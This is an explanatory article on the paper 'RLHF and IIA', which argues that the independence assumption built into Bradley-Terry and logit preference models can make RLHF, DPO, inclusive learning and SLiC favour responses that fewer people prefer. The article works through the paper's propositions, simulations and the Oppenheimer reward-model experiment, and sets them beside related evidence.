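# "RLHF and IIA: Perverse Incentives": how Bradley-Terry preference models can reward the wrong responses

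## Preference models and the independence assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's choices among its responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) argues that existing RLHF algorithms rely on models of human choice that assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a rule about how people's choices shift when the options change. The paper argues that preferences over text break this rule, and that the mismatch can train a language model to give the responses that most people like less.

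Wanqiao Xu of Stanford University wrote *RLHF and IIA* with Shi Dong, Xiuyuan Lu, Grace Lam, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy. Google DeepMind lists the paper among its publications and marks Xu as an external author. The group posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 2 December 2023 and revised it twice, the last time on 1 February 2024. In the first abstract, they warned of "egregious behavior" when developers change the format of their queries or the learning algorithm. By the time Xu and colleagues presented a poster at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024, the abstract contained the milder claim that the incentives "hinder innovations" in query formats and learning algorithms. The organizers of the workshop, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, wanted more scrutiny of the assumptions that alignment methods make about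 human feedback. The workshop used double-blind review and published no proceedings, according to ICML's *Call for Papers* (2024).

### From choices to a tuned policy

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to produce text. For a given prompt, the developer samples a few responses, usually two, and shows them to an annotator, who picks one. Write $Y$ for the response set on show, $x$ for the response the annotator picks, and $D$ for the dataset of all such pairs $(Y, x)$. The developer then trains a reward model $r$, which gives every response a single score, by minimizing

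$$L_{\text{reward}}(r) = -\sum_{(Y,x)\in D} \ln \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y\in Y} e^{r(y)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. This loss is a cross-entropy and falls as those probabilities rise, so minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes maximum likelihood estimation as the general way of deriving rewards in RLHF.

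The last step tunes the policy $\pi$, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. With $\pi_0$ for the base policy, the model before tuning, the second loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}}(\pi) = -|D| \sum_{x} \pi(x)\, r(x) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The sum is the expected reward of the policy's responses, and Xu and colleagues multiply it by the size of the dataset, $|D|$. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the base policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because only the reward is multiplied by $|D|$, more data weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

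The policy that minimizes this loss has $\pi(x)$ proportional to $\pi_0(x)\, e^{|D| r(x)/\beta}$. Suppose $|D|/\beta$ is 100 and one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's. Tuning then multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Unless the base policy almost never gives that response, the tuned policy will give it nearly every time. A small error in the rewards therefore does little harm unless it ranks the wrong response highest, which can make the tuned policy give that response nearly every time.

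### The logit model, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

The fraction inside the reward loss is a theory of how people choose. Economists call it the logit model:

$$P(x \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y\in Y} e^{r(y)}}$$

Each response x has a weight, $e^{r(x)}$, and people pick it in proportion to that weight. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this rule in 1959, and *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) interprets the weight as a measure of desirability. If responses A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the model predicts that half of all people pick A, a third pick B and a sixth pick C.

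With only two responses on show, the same formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It depends on nothing but the difference in reward:

$$P(x \mid \{x,y\}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

In the example, A beats B three times in five. Most RLHF data consists of pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of tuning methods, still presents this formula as the first assumption to examine. The survey also lists ways people's preferences depart from it. One is a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single list of scores can reproduce those preferences.

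The Plackett-Luce model extends the logit model to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks a favorite from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. The ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 × 1, which is 1/3. Every step is a logit choice, so the logit model's assumptions about people also apply to the ranking model.

What does it assume? The random-utility reading of the formula makes this easier to see. Let each person have a private reward for each response,

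$$u(x) = r(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the base reward common to everyone and $\varepsilon(x)$ is noise: a separate, independent draw for every person and every response from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Each person picks the response with the highest private reward. For a Gumbel draw, the chance that $u(y)$ falls below some level $t$ is $\exp(-e^{r(y)-t})$. Because the draws are independent, the chance that all the rivals of $x$ fall below $t$ is the product of such terms, and in the product the weights $e^{r(y)}$ simply add up. Averaging over every level that $u(x)$ might reach gives the weight of $x$ divided by the total weight, which is the logit formula. Gul and colleagues credit this construction to Holman and Marley in the 1960s and to Daniel McFadden in 1978.

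The independence of the draws is a strong assumption about people. Take two responses that mean the same thing and have the same base reward. Anyone who likes one will like the other just as much, so a person's second draw should equal the first. Independent draws instead give the pair two chances at a high private reward. The better of the two behaves like a single response whose base reward is higher by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and a third paraphrase would raise the bonus to $\ln 3$. The bonus comes entirely from repeating the answer, since nobody likes it any more than before. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same defect in terms of prediction. Under the logit model, a user's past choices do not change the average utility of any unseen response.

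### Luce's ratio condition

IIA, in the sense that matters for the logit model, is a condition on ratios. For any two responses $x$ and $y$, and any two response sets $Y$ and $Y'$ that contain them both,

$$\frac{P(x \mid Y)}{P(y \mid Y)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y')}{P(y \mid Y')}$$

Adding or removing other responses may change both probabilities, but only in the same proportion. The logit model satisfies this condition because both sides equal $e^{r(x)-r(y)}$. The converse also holds if every response has some chance of being chosen. If each response's weight is its probability in the largest possible response set, the ratio condition fixes the probabilities in all smaller sets, and they follow the logit formula. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the logit the only random-utility model with this property. A developer who trains a reward model with the loss above is therefore assuming IIA, even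 if only implicitly.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the independence assumption using three one-word responses: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of all people want a dog, and the other half want a cat and are indifferent between "cat" and "feline". When the choice is between "dog" and "cat", each gets 1/2. If "feline" is added, "dog" should keep its 1/2, while "cat" and "feline" split the other half. But under the logit model, "dog" and "cat" must keep their one-to-one ratio, and "feline" must match "cat", so each gets 1/3. The model therefore predicts that a third of the people who want a dog will choose another response, even though their preferences have not changed.

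| Response set | Model | "dog" | "cat" | "feline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", "cat" | Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| "dog", "cat", "feline" | Logit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "dog", "cat", "feline" | Two camps | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Pavlo Blavatskyy's article *Debreu’s choice model* identifies it as the source of the red bus and blue bus example. In this example, a traveler chooses between a car and a blue bus. Adding an otherwise identical red bus should halve the blue bus's share and leave the car's unchanged.

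Economists recognized the problem with IIA long before anyone tuned a language model. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated noise instead.

### Arrow's condition has the same name

Later papers on RLHF use "IIA" in a different sense, so the papers can seem to contradict each other. This other meaning comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work in 1951 founded modern social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Arrow's condition applies to the combining rule. In the version that Abhilash Mishra gives in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), the rule's ranking of two alternatives must not depend on what people think of a third. Luce presented his axiom as a probabilistic counterpart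 of Arrow's, which helps explain the shared name. Xu and colleagues cite both men for the name but use Luce's condition.

RLHF can satisfy Luce's condition and violate Arrow's. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes a known result: the rewards that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an alternative one point each time a voter places it above another. Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two others rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B receives the highest reward even though three of the five people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A wins by 3 points to 2. Removing C therefore reverses the collective order of A and B, which Arrow's condition forbids. Yet the reward models trained with and without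 C each satisfy Luce's condition, because each predicts the same ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B in any response set.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with simulated preferences. Given two alternatives, the RLHF-trained policy gave almost all its probability to the one the majority preferred. When a third was added, the policy gave almost all its probability to the other of the original two. The paper's conclusion that RLHF violates IIA and Xu and colleagues' claim that RLHF assumes IIA are both correct.

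The two conditions also call for different kinds of criticism. Luce's is a factual claim about how people choose, so a reward model that relies on it is wrong about people when they don't choose that way. Arrow's is a standard of fairness or good sense for a voting rule, and there are reasons to give it up. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, any rule that meets this standard, produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimous preferences must let one person decide everything. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) draws the usual lesson that a rule must weaken Arrow's condition to avoid dictators and vetoes. Many respectable voting rules fail the condition, so an RLHF system that fails it is not unusual.

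### The dichotomy model

To study the consequences of that mistake, Xu and colleagues use a population whose preferences they know exactly. Their dichotomy model generalizes the example of the dog people and the cat people. It divides responses into two categories, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and people into two types. A share $p$ of the population is type 1 and wants a response from $M_1$, while the remaining $1-p$ want one from $M_2$. People are indifferent between responses within the category they want, so they pick one at random. If no response from that category is available, they pick at random from the others.

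Let a response set contain $n_1$ responses from the first category and $n_2$ from the second, with at least one of each. A given response $x$ from $M_1$ then has probability $p/n_1$, a given response $y$ from $M_2$ has probability $(1-p)/n_2$, and their ratio is

$$\frac{P(x \mid Y)}{P(y \mid Y)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

Luce's condition requires this ratio to be the same in every response set. The ratio depends on $n_1$ and $n_2$, so the condition fails when the mix of categories changes. In random-utility terms, the private rewards of all the responses in a category are correlated, which independent noise rules out.

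Xu and colleagues built the model to make the failure easy to see, not to describe real annotators. Few populations split cleanly in two, and few people are perfectly indifferent between two wordings. Whether two responses count as duplicates also depends on the person choosing. Gul and colleagues note that buses of different colors are interchangeable only to a traveler who does not care about color, and "cat" and "feline" would likewise differ for an annotator who dislikes stiff prose. The case against IIA can still hold, because it requires only some overlap in what people like about different responses, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also cite 2016 work by Benson and others that found violations of IIA in many datasets of real choices outside language models.

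A Bradley-Terry model can fit the dichotomy model's pairwise choices exactly, which helps to explain why the problem could go unnoticed. If every response in $M_1$ has reward $\ln p$ and every response in $M_2$ has reward $\ln(1-p)$, the Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts a split of $p$ to $1-p$ for a pair with one response from each category, and an even split for a pair from the same category. No number of pairwise comparisons from this population would therefore reveal the error in the model's assumption, which appears only when a response set has three or more responses.

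## Choosing among three or more responses

Response sets of three or more occur in ordinary products. Xu and colleagues give the example of a language model that suggests replies to a human agent helping a customer. The agent picks one suggestion or writes a reply by hand, and the developer can train on these picks. The logit formula handles such data without any change to the code, but the rewards it produces can rank the responses in the wrong order.

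### How the less popular answer gets the higher reward

Suppose a population follows the dichotomy model, with 60% of people wanting a response from $M_1$ and 40% wanting one from $M_2$. Everyone chooses among the same three responses: $y_1$ and $y_2$ from $M_1$, and $y_3$ from $M_2$. The majority splits evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so each gets 30% of the choices. Everyone in the minority chooses $y_3$, which gets 40%.

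With enough data, minimizing the reward loss makes the model's predicted probabilities match these shares. The match requires

$$\frac{e^{r(y_3)}}{e^{r(y_1)}} = \frac{0.4}{0.3}, \qquad r(y_3) - r(y_1) = \ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

The minority's response therefore gets the highest reward. The training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the model fits the three-response data perfectly. The error shows up when the developer uses the same rewards to predict a choice between $y_1$ and $y_3$ alone. The model predicts that $y_3$ wins 4 times in 7 (57%), but it actually wins 40% of the time.

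Suppose we remove $y_1$ and collect the data again from the same people, whose tastes have not changed. The majority no longer splits, so $y_2$ gets 0.6 and $y_3$ gets 0.4. The fitted rewards now favor $y_2$ by $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41. In the first reward model, the low share of $y_1$ counted as evidence that people liked it less, but its share was low because the majority split between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

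### When the majority loses

In practice, the mix of responses varies from one set to the next. Proposition 4 of *RLHF and IIA* covers this case under simplifying assumptions. It assumes that annotators follow the dichotomy model and that every response set has the same size, $k$. The base policy generates each response in a set independently, and all responses in the same category are equally likely. The reward model has two parameters, one reward for each category, and the policy also treats all responses in a category alike.

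Let $p$ be the share of people who want a response from $M_1$, and let $\zeta$ be the probability that the base policy gives one. The proposition states that if $k$ is at least 3 and $p < F(\zeta)$, where

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

then the probability that the tuned policy gives a response from $M_1$ goes to zero as the dataset grows.

The threshold $F(\zeta)$ is the average share of $M_1$ responses in the sets that contain both categories. Across all sets, the average share is $\zeta$. Sets made up entirely of $M_1$ responses contribute $\zeta^k$ to that average, which the numerator subtracts. The denominator is the probability that a set contains both categories. Sets with only one category are irrelevant because the annotator can't choose between categories.

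So a category gets the lower reward when, across the mixed sets, its share of the choices is smaller than its share of the responses on offer. Suppose the two rewards start out equal. The logit formula then predicts that people pick from $M_1$ with probability equal to its share of the responses in front of them, which averages out to $F(\zeta)$. If people actually pick from $M_1$ less often than that, lowering its reward improves the fit, and because the loss is convex, its minimum must lie in that direction. A reward model with more parameters would have the same problem, because the responses in a category are interchangeable in this population and the best fit still gives them all the same reward.

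For two responses, the formula gives a threshold of 1/2 for any base policy, so a majority always wins. For three responses the threshold is $(1+\zeta)/3$, and as $k$ grows it approaches $\zeta$. The table gives the threshold for three base policies, and a majority smaller than the threshold loses.

| Responses per set | $\zeta = 0.6$ | $\zeta = 0.8$ | $\zeta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
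| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The columns show that, perversely, the more often the base policy gives people what the majority wants, the larger the majority has to be for its preference to survive tuning. If the base policy gives both categories equally often, the threshold stays at 1/2 and the majority wins at any set size. The bias is against whichever category is more common in the response sets, so it hurts the majority only when the majority prefers that category.

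The formula also limits how large a majority can be overturned. A mixed set of $k$ responses contains at most $k-1$ from the majority's category, so the threshold is always below $(k-1)/k$, a limit that rises with $k$. Sets of three cannot overturn a majority of two thirds or more, and sets of four cannot overturn one of three quarters or more.

### From a small error to a complete reversal

Xu and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They gave $M_1$ ten responses and $M_2$ a hundred, set $p$ to 0.6, $\zeta$ to 0.8 and the penalty constant $\beta$ to 1, and averaged each curve over a hundred runs. When the response sets were pairs, the tuned policy consistently gave $M_1$ responses as the dataset grew. With larger sets, it consistently gave $M_2$ responses, even though only 40% of the simulated population wanted them and the base policy had given them only 20% of the time.

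These settings put sets of three exactly on the boundary, since $(1+0.8)/3$ is 0.6. The proposition requires $p$ to be strictly below the threshold, so four is the smallest set size it covers here. With three, the fitted rewards differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size. But the policy loss multiplies rewards by the full size of the dataset, so each run still ends up almost entirely in one category or the other, by chance.

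The same multiplication explains why the policy moves entirely to the minority's category when sets are larger. For sets of four, the best fit has a reward gap of about 0.30 in favor of $M_2$. More data does not widen this gap, but the tuned policy multiplies the odds of $M_2$ over $M_1$ by $e^{0.30|D|/\beta}$. These odds start at 1 to 4. If the fitted gap is already at its long-run value, twenty choices raise them to nearly 100 to 1.

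The complete reversal depends on how Xu and colleagues wrote the policy loss. If a developer instead fixes $|D|/\beta$ at 10 for every dataset size, the same gap turns odds of 4 to 1 in favor into about 5 to 1 against. The policy still moves in the wrong direction, but more data does not move it further.

Proposition 5 extends the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that tunes the policy on preference data without training a separate reward model. DPO takes the formula for the policy that minimizes the policy loss and solves it for the reward:

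$$r(x) = \frac{\beta}{|D|} \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels out of the logit fraction. Substituting the rest into the reward loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy. Every policy has the same loss as its corresponding reward model, so the two methods have the same optimum whenever the reward loss has a minimum. DPO skips a step in the computation but still relies on the same theory of choice. Xu and colleagues add that other methods in the ΨPO family, which generalizes DPO and standard RLHF, fail in the same way with larger response sets.

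### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether a real reward model makes the same mistake, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled 200 answers from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 100 for training and validation and 100 for testing. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added background such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project.

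GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each choice, it received one of two instructions at random. With probability 0.3, the instruction described someone who wanted a concise answer, and GPT-4 usually picked a GPT-3.5 answer. With probability 0.7, the instruction described someone who wanted to learn more, and it usually picked a GPT-4 answer. Overall, the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

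The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. In the first, every query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. In the second, every query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They trained a reward model based on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 (XXS) on each set for 150 steps and averaged the results over three random seeds. The test set had 1,000 pairs, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer.

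The reward model trained on pairs matched the simulated annotators' choices about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The model trained on sets of four matched their choices less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. An accuracy of 70% is about the best possible, because a reward model has no information about which instruction the annotator received. A model that always scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher would have an accuracy of about 30%.

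This outcome depends on both the size of the majority and the three-to-one mix. If a share $p$ of annotators want a GPT-4 answer and split evenly among three, each gets $p/3$, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets $1-p$. The GPT-3.5 answer leads only if $p$ is below 75%, and the experiment's 70% is not far below that threshold. With two GPT-4 answers to one from GPT-3.5, the threshold drops to two thirds, and the same annotators should have produced a reward model with the correct order. The researchers set the mix by hand. If a single base policy had generated all four answers, it would have needed to give the informative kind about 88% of the time for a 70% majority to lose.

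Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with an example that contains a mistake. They imagine an annotator who picks the concise answer with probability 2/5 when there is one answer of each kind. They write that, under IIA, offering three informative answers would raise this probability to 2/3. It would actually fall to 2/11, because the concise answer has weight 2 and each informative answer has weight 3, which gives 2/(2+9). The figure of 2/3 comes from the opposite inference, from choices among four answers to a choice between two. Suppose the annotator is indifferent among the informative answers and still picks the concise one with probability 2/5 when there are three of them. Each informative answer then has probability 1/5, and a logit model fitted to those choices gives the concise answer twice the weight of any other. The model therefore predicts that the concise answer wins a pair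 with probability 2/3, when the true probability is 2/5. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the experiment required this second inference from the reward model.

The experiment shows that the simulated annotators violate IIA. If they pick a GPT-4 answer 70% of the time in pairs, IIA implies that they should pick one 87.5% of the time when there are three of them. The observed rate stayed at about 70%. But the design largely guaranteed this, because the two instructions created two groups much like those in the dichotomy model. Human annotators might have weaker or more mixed preferences, and they might care which of the three informative answers they get. Xu and colleagues report that other prompts gave similar results but present only this one. They also did not tune a policy on the reward model, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about what a language model would write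 after tuning.

### Evidence that people violate IIA

Whether the failure matters outside simulations depends on how people choose. Much of the evidence comes from choices unrelated to language models. In 2016, Austin Benson, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins developed statistical tests that count violations of IIA. In a 2017 talk covering this line of work, *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins's answer to whether IIA holds was "Sometimes yes, sometimes no." He described applications to clicks on Japanese restaurants in search results, the next genre that people played on a music service, and transport choices.

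Newer evidence comes from similarity judgments, in which people pick the option that most resembles a given item. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) applied two tests to such data and found strong evidence against IIA in both. It also found that the respondents were homogeneous. A population can violate IIA because it mixes people with different tastes, as in the dichotomy model, but a homogeneous group that violates it must be reacting to the set of options itself. Grouping annotators by taste would therefore not fully solve the problem.

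A real violation of IIA can make little difference to predictions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues compared the logit model with one that allows correlated preferences, using data on sushi, jokes and films. On one sushi dataset, allowing correlation raised the median accuracy in predicting a person's choice between two items from 66% to 68%. On the jokes and films, accuracy barely changed. But those datasets contain few items as similar as two paraphrases of the same answer, and the logit model is least accurate when items are close substitutes.

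Some tests on model responses use AI judges instead of people. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked two Llama 3 models to rank sets of three responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two flipped. It flipped in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the judge and on whether the replaced response came first or last. Flips were more common with the smaller judge. Some of them may be ordinary inconsistency, because the count includes any flips that would occur if a judge ranked the same set twice.

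*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) did control for such noise and tested near-duplicates directly. The researchers studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The task was to label customer requests. On requests where a wrong label was a serious rival, Jev gave the correct label an average probability of 0.656. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong label, that probability should have fallen to about 0.49 under Luce's condition, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase's probability came almost entirely from the label it copied, as with "feline" and "cat". However, the paraphrase received only about a third of the two labels' combined probability, whereas perfect duplicates would split it evenly.

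The same study tested a second model, Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities, as a reward model combined with the logit formula does. Kev-4B came close to Luce's prediction, and the correct label lost much of its probability to the paraphrase. Together, the two results reproduce the mismatch that Xu and colleagues describe, since the first model chose roughly as the dichotomy model would and Kev-4B cannot represent such choices. But neither system is a person, and the options were short labels, not full responses.

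*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines the question on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Votes on pairs can reveal some failures of Luce's condition, because the condition requires odds to multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1. The dichotomy model passes this test, though, so the test is not enough on its own.

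A general test is also impractical. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that any test that reliably catches every kind of violation needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. Tests that look for violations in a specific collection of response sets can need far fewer samples. For example, a developer could show one group of annotators two equally popular answers, and show another group the same two plus a paraphrase of the second. As with "dog", the first answer's share would fall to a third if IIA holds and stay at a half if people treat the paraphrase as a duplicate. A few hundred annotators would be enough to tell the difference.

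## Failures that remain with pairwise comparisons

Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" when standard RLHF uses pairwise comparisons. In the dichotomy model, these comparisons always lead to a higher reward for the majority's category. But even when every response set is a pair, RLHF can fail because of how the algorithm turns choices into a policy, or because no single list of rewards can describe the population's preferences.

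### Inclusive learning and SLiC

Standard RLHF moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, so the responses preferred by a 60% majority can end up as nearly all of the output. Inclusive learning instead aims to produce each kind of response in proportion to the share of people who want it. If 60% of people want one kind and 40% want another, the policy should produce them 60% and 40% of the time. Three of the paper's authors introduced the inclusive learning algorithm with Dilip Arumugam in May 2023, so they are criticizing their own earlier work.

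Inclusive learning has no separate reward model. It takes the logarithm of the policy's own probability as the reward, which makes the weight $e^{r(x)}$ in the logit formula equal to $\pi(x)$:

$$L_{\text{IL}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(Y,x)\in D} \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\sum_{y\in Y}\pi(y)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also works directly on the policy's probabilities. For pairs in which the annotator chose $x$ over $y$, its loss is

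$$L_{\text{SLiC}}(\pi) = \sum_{(Y,x)\in D} \max\!\left(0,\ \delta + \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(x)}\right) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A pair stops contributing to this loss once the chosen response is at least $e^{\delta}$ times as probable as the rejected one.

Suppose 60% of people want a response from $M_1$, which contains 10 responses, and 40% want one from $M_2$, which contains $n$. Annotators who see one response of each kind pick the $M_1$ response 60% of the time. With enough data the penalty hardly matters, and inclusive learning matches those odds by making each response in $M_1$ 3/2 times as probable as each response in $M_2$. The categories' total probabilities are then in the ratio $10 \times 3$ to $n \times 2$, so

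$$\pi(M_1) = \frac{15}{15+n}$$

The same reasoning applies to SLiC. If a majority of any size prefers $M_1$, the loss is lowest when each response in $M_1$ is exactly $e^{\delta}$ times as probable as each response in $M_2$, so $\pi(M_1) = 10e^{\delta}/(10e^{\delta}+n)$.

| Responses in $M_2$ | $\pi(M_1)$, inclusive learning | $\pi(M_1)$, SLiC with $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
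| 100 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

Inclusive learning reaches its target of 60% only when the categories are the same size. In every row, the same people make the same choices between the same kinds of response, and only the number of wordings changes.

IIA causes these failures. Annotators reveal the odds between two responses shown side by side, and the algorithm assumes that each pair keeps the same odds when every other possible response is also available. The tuned policy is in effect the logit model's prediction for a choice among everything the language model could write. "Dog" loses probability to "cat" and "feline" in the same way as before, but the list of synonyms may now be enormous.

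Proposition 6 of *RLHF and IIA* generalizes the result for inclusive learning. It assumes dichotomy-model annotators, response sets of two or more, and a policy that treats all responses in a category alike. With the size of $M_1$ fixed, $\pi(M_1)$ goes to zero as $M_2$ grows, and the probability that a dataset leads to this outcome approaches one as datasets get larger. Proposition 7 gives the same result for SLiC with pairs. Both propositions hold however large the majority is. If 99% of people wanted one of the 10 responses in $M_1$, inclusive learning would still give $M_2$ more than half of the probability once $M_2$ had over 990 responses. The penalty for leaving the base policy can't prevent this. If the base policy gives $M_2$ responses 20% of the time, moving all the probability to $M_2$ adds only $\beta \ln 5$ to the loss, however many wordings $M_2$ has.

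Standard RLHF and DPO avoid this failure because they multiply the base policy's odds between the two categories by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward, the size of the dataset and $\beta$. The number of responses in each category doesn't affect this factor. If $M_2$ had ten times as many wordings but the same total probability under the base policy, each wording would start with a tenth as much. But the result depends on the base policy's split between the categories. With $|D|/\beta$ set to 1 and a base policy that favors $M_1$ by 4 to 1, the tuned odds are $4 \times 3/2$, or 6 to 1, for any $n$, rather than the 60–40 split that inclusive learning was meant to produce.

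Pairwise data may not even reveal what the right split is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an algorithm given only pairwise preferences cannot always match each response's probability to the share of people who like it best. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favorite. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but now A is nobody's favorite. This problem does not appear in the dichotomy model because, with only two categories, one percentage describes the whole population.

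### The predicted bias toward long responses

Xu and colleagues use the two propositions to predict how inclusive learning and SLiC will behave in practice. Suppose two ideas would each answer a prompt, one that takes about ten words to express and one that takes about a thousand. The long idea has far more roughly equivalent wordings, so both methods should tend to express it even if 60% of people prefer the short one.

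The difference in the number of wordings can be huge. If one word in ten has a single synonym that works equally well, a ten-word answer has 2 wordings and a thousand-word answer has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A 60% majority has almost no effect compared with a difference that large. The effect on a real policy would probably be less extreme, because the base policy gives some wordings much higher probability than others, and limited training would preserve much of that imbalance.

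The paper does not test the prediction. Its Oppenheimer experiment trained only reward models, and its simulations of inclusive learning used abstract categories instead of text. Longer outputs after tuning would not alone confirm the prediction, since annotators may like long answers. A better test would be to tune the same base policy on the same pairs with inclusive learning and with DPO, and check whether inclusive learning lengthened the responses more.

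### Why the mix of responses affects a pairwise reward model

Standard RLHF avoids the problem with wordings in the policy, but near-duplicate responses can still distort the reward model because of how the Bradley-Terry loss behaves when no set of rewards fits the data exactly.

Write $P(x \succ y)$ for the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$, and suppose the data contain every pair equally often. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in $r(x)$ cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response $x$,

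$$\sum_{y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}} = \sum_{y} P(x\succ y)$$

Both sums include $y = x$, which adds 1/2 to each side. The equation requires the predicted wins of $x$ to add up to its actual wins, even if its predictions against individual opponents are wrong. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response, so the rewards rank responses by average win rate, as the Borda count does.

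*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose work on paired comparisons came before Bradley and Terry's. The early versions assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the preferences. The ranking result does not need that assumption, so it also applies to populations that the model describes badly.

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so adding duplicate responses can change it. Suppose a prompt has a short answer, a full answer and a rambling one. Most annotators (70%) rank the answers short, full, rambling. The other 30% strongly dislike short answers and rank the three full, rambling, short. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a second rambling answer that everyone considers equivalent to the first.

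| Answer | Beats short | Beats full | Beats rambling | Average win rate | Average with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Full | 30% | – | 100% | 65% | 77% |
| Rambling | 30% | 0% | – | 15% | 27% |

The short answer is the favorite of 70% of annotators, so it beats each of the others by 70 to 30, and at first it gets the highest reward. Adding a duplicate of the last-place answer gives the full answer a second opponent that it always beats. This moves the full answer to the top, although no annotator's preferences have changed. As in the earlier examples, tuning can then make the policy produce the top answer nearly all the time, even if its lead in reward is small.

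Duplicates can arise unintentionally when a base policy generates the pairs, because each opponent then counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it. In this example, the full answer ranks above the short one whenever rambling answers make up more than 40% of the responses. Halpern and colleagues expect such imbalances to be common because a language model's output tends to concentrate on a few ways of answering, each with many paraphrases.

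The dichotomy model does not have this problem, because the Bradley-Terry model fits the dichotomy model's pairwise choices exactly, whichever pairs the data contain. The problem in the example arises because each annotator is consistent, but no single list of rewards can reproduce the annotators' combined percentages.

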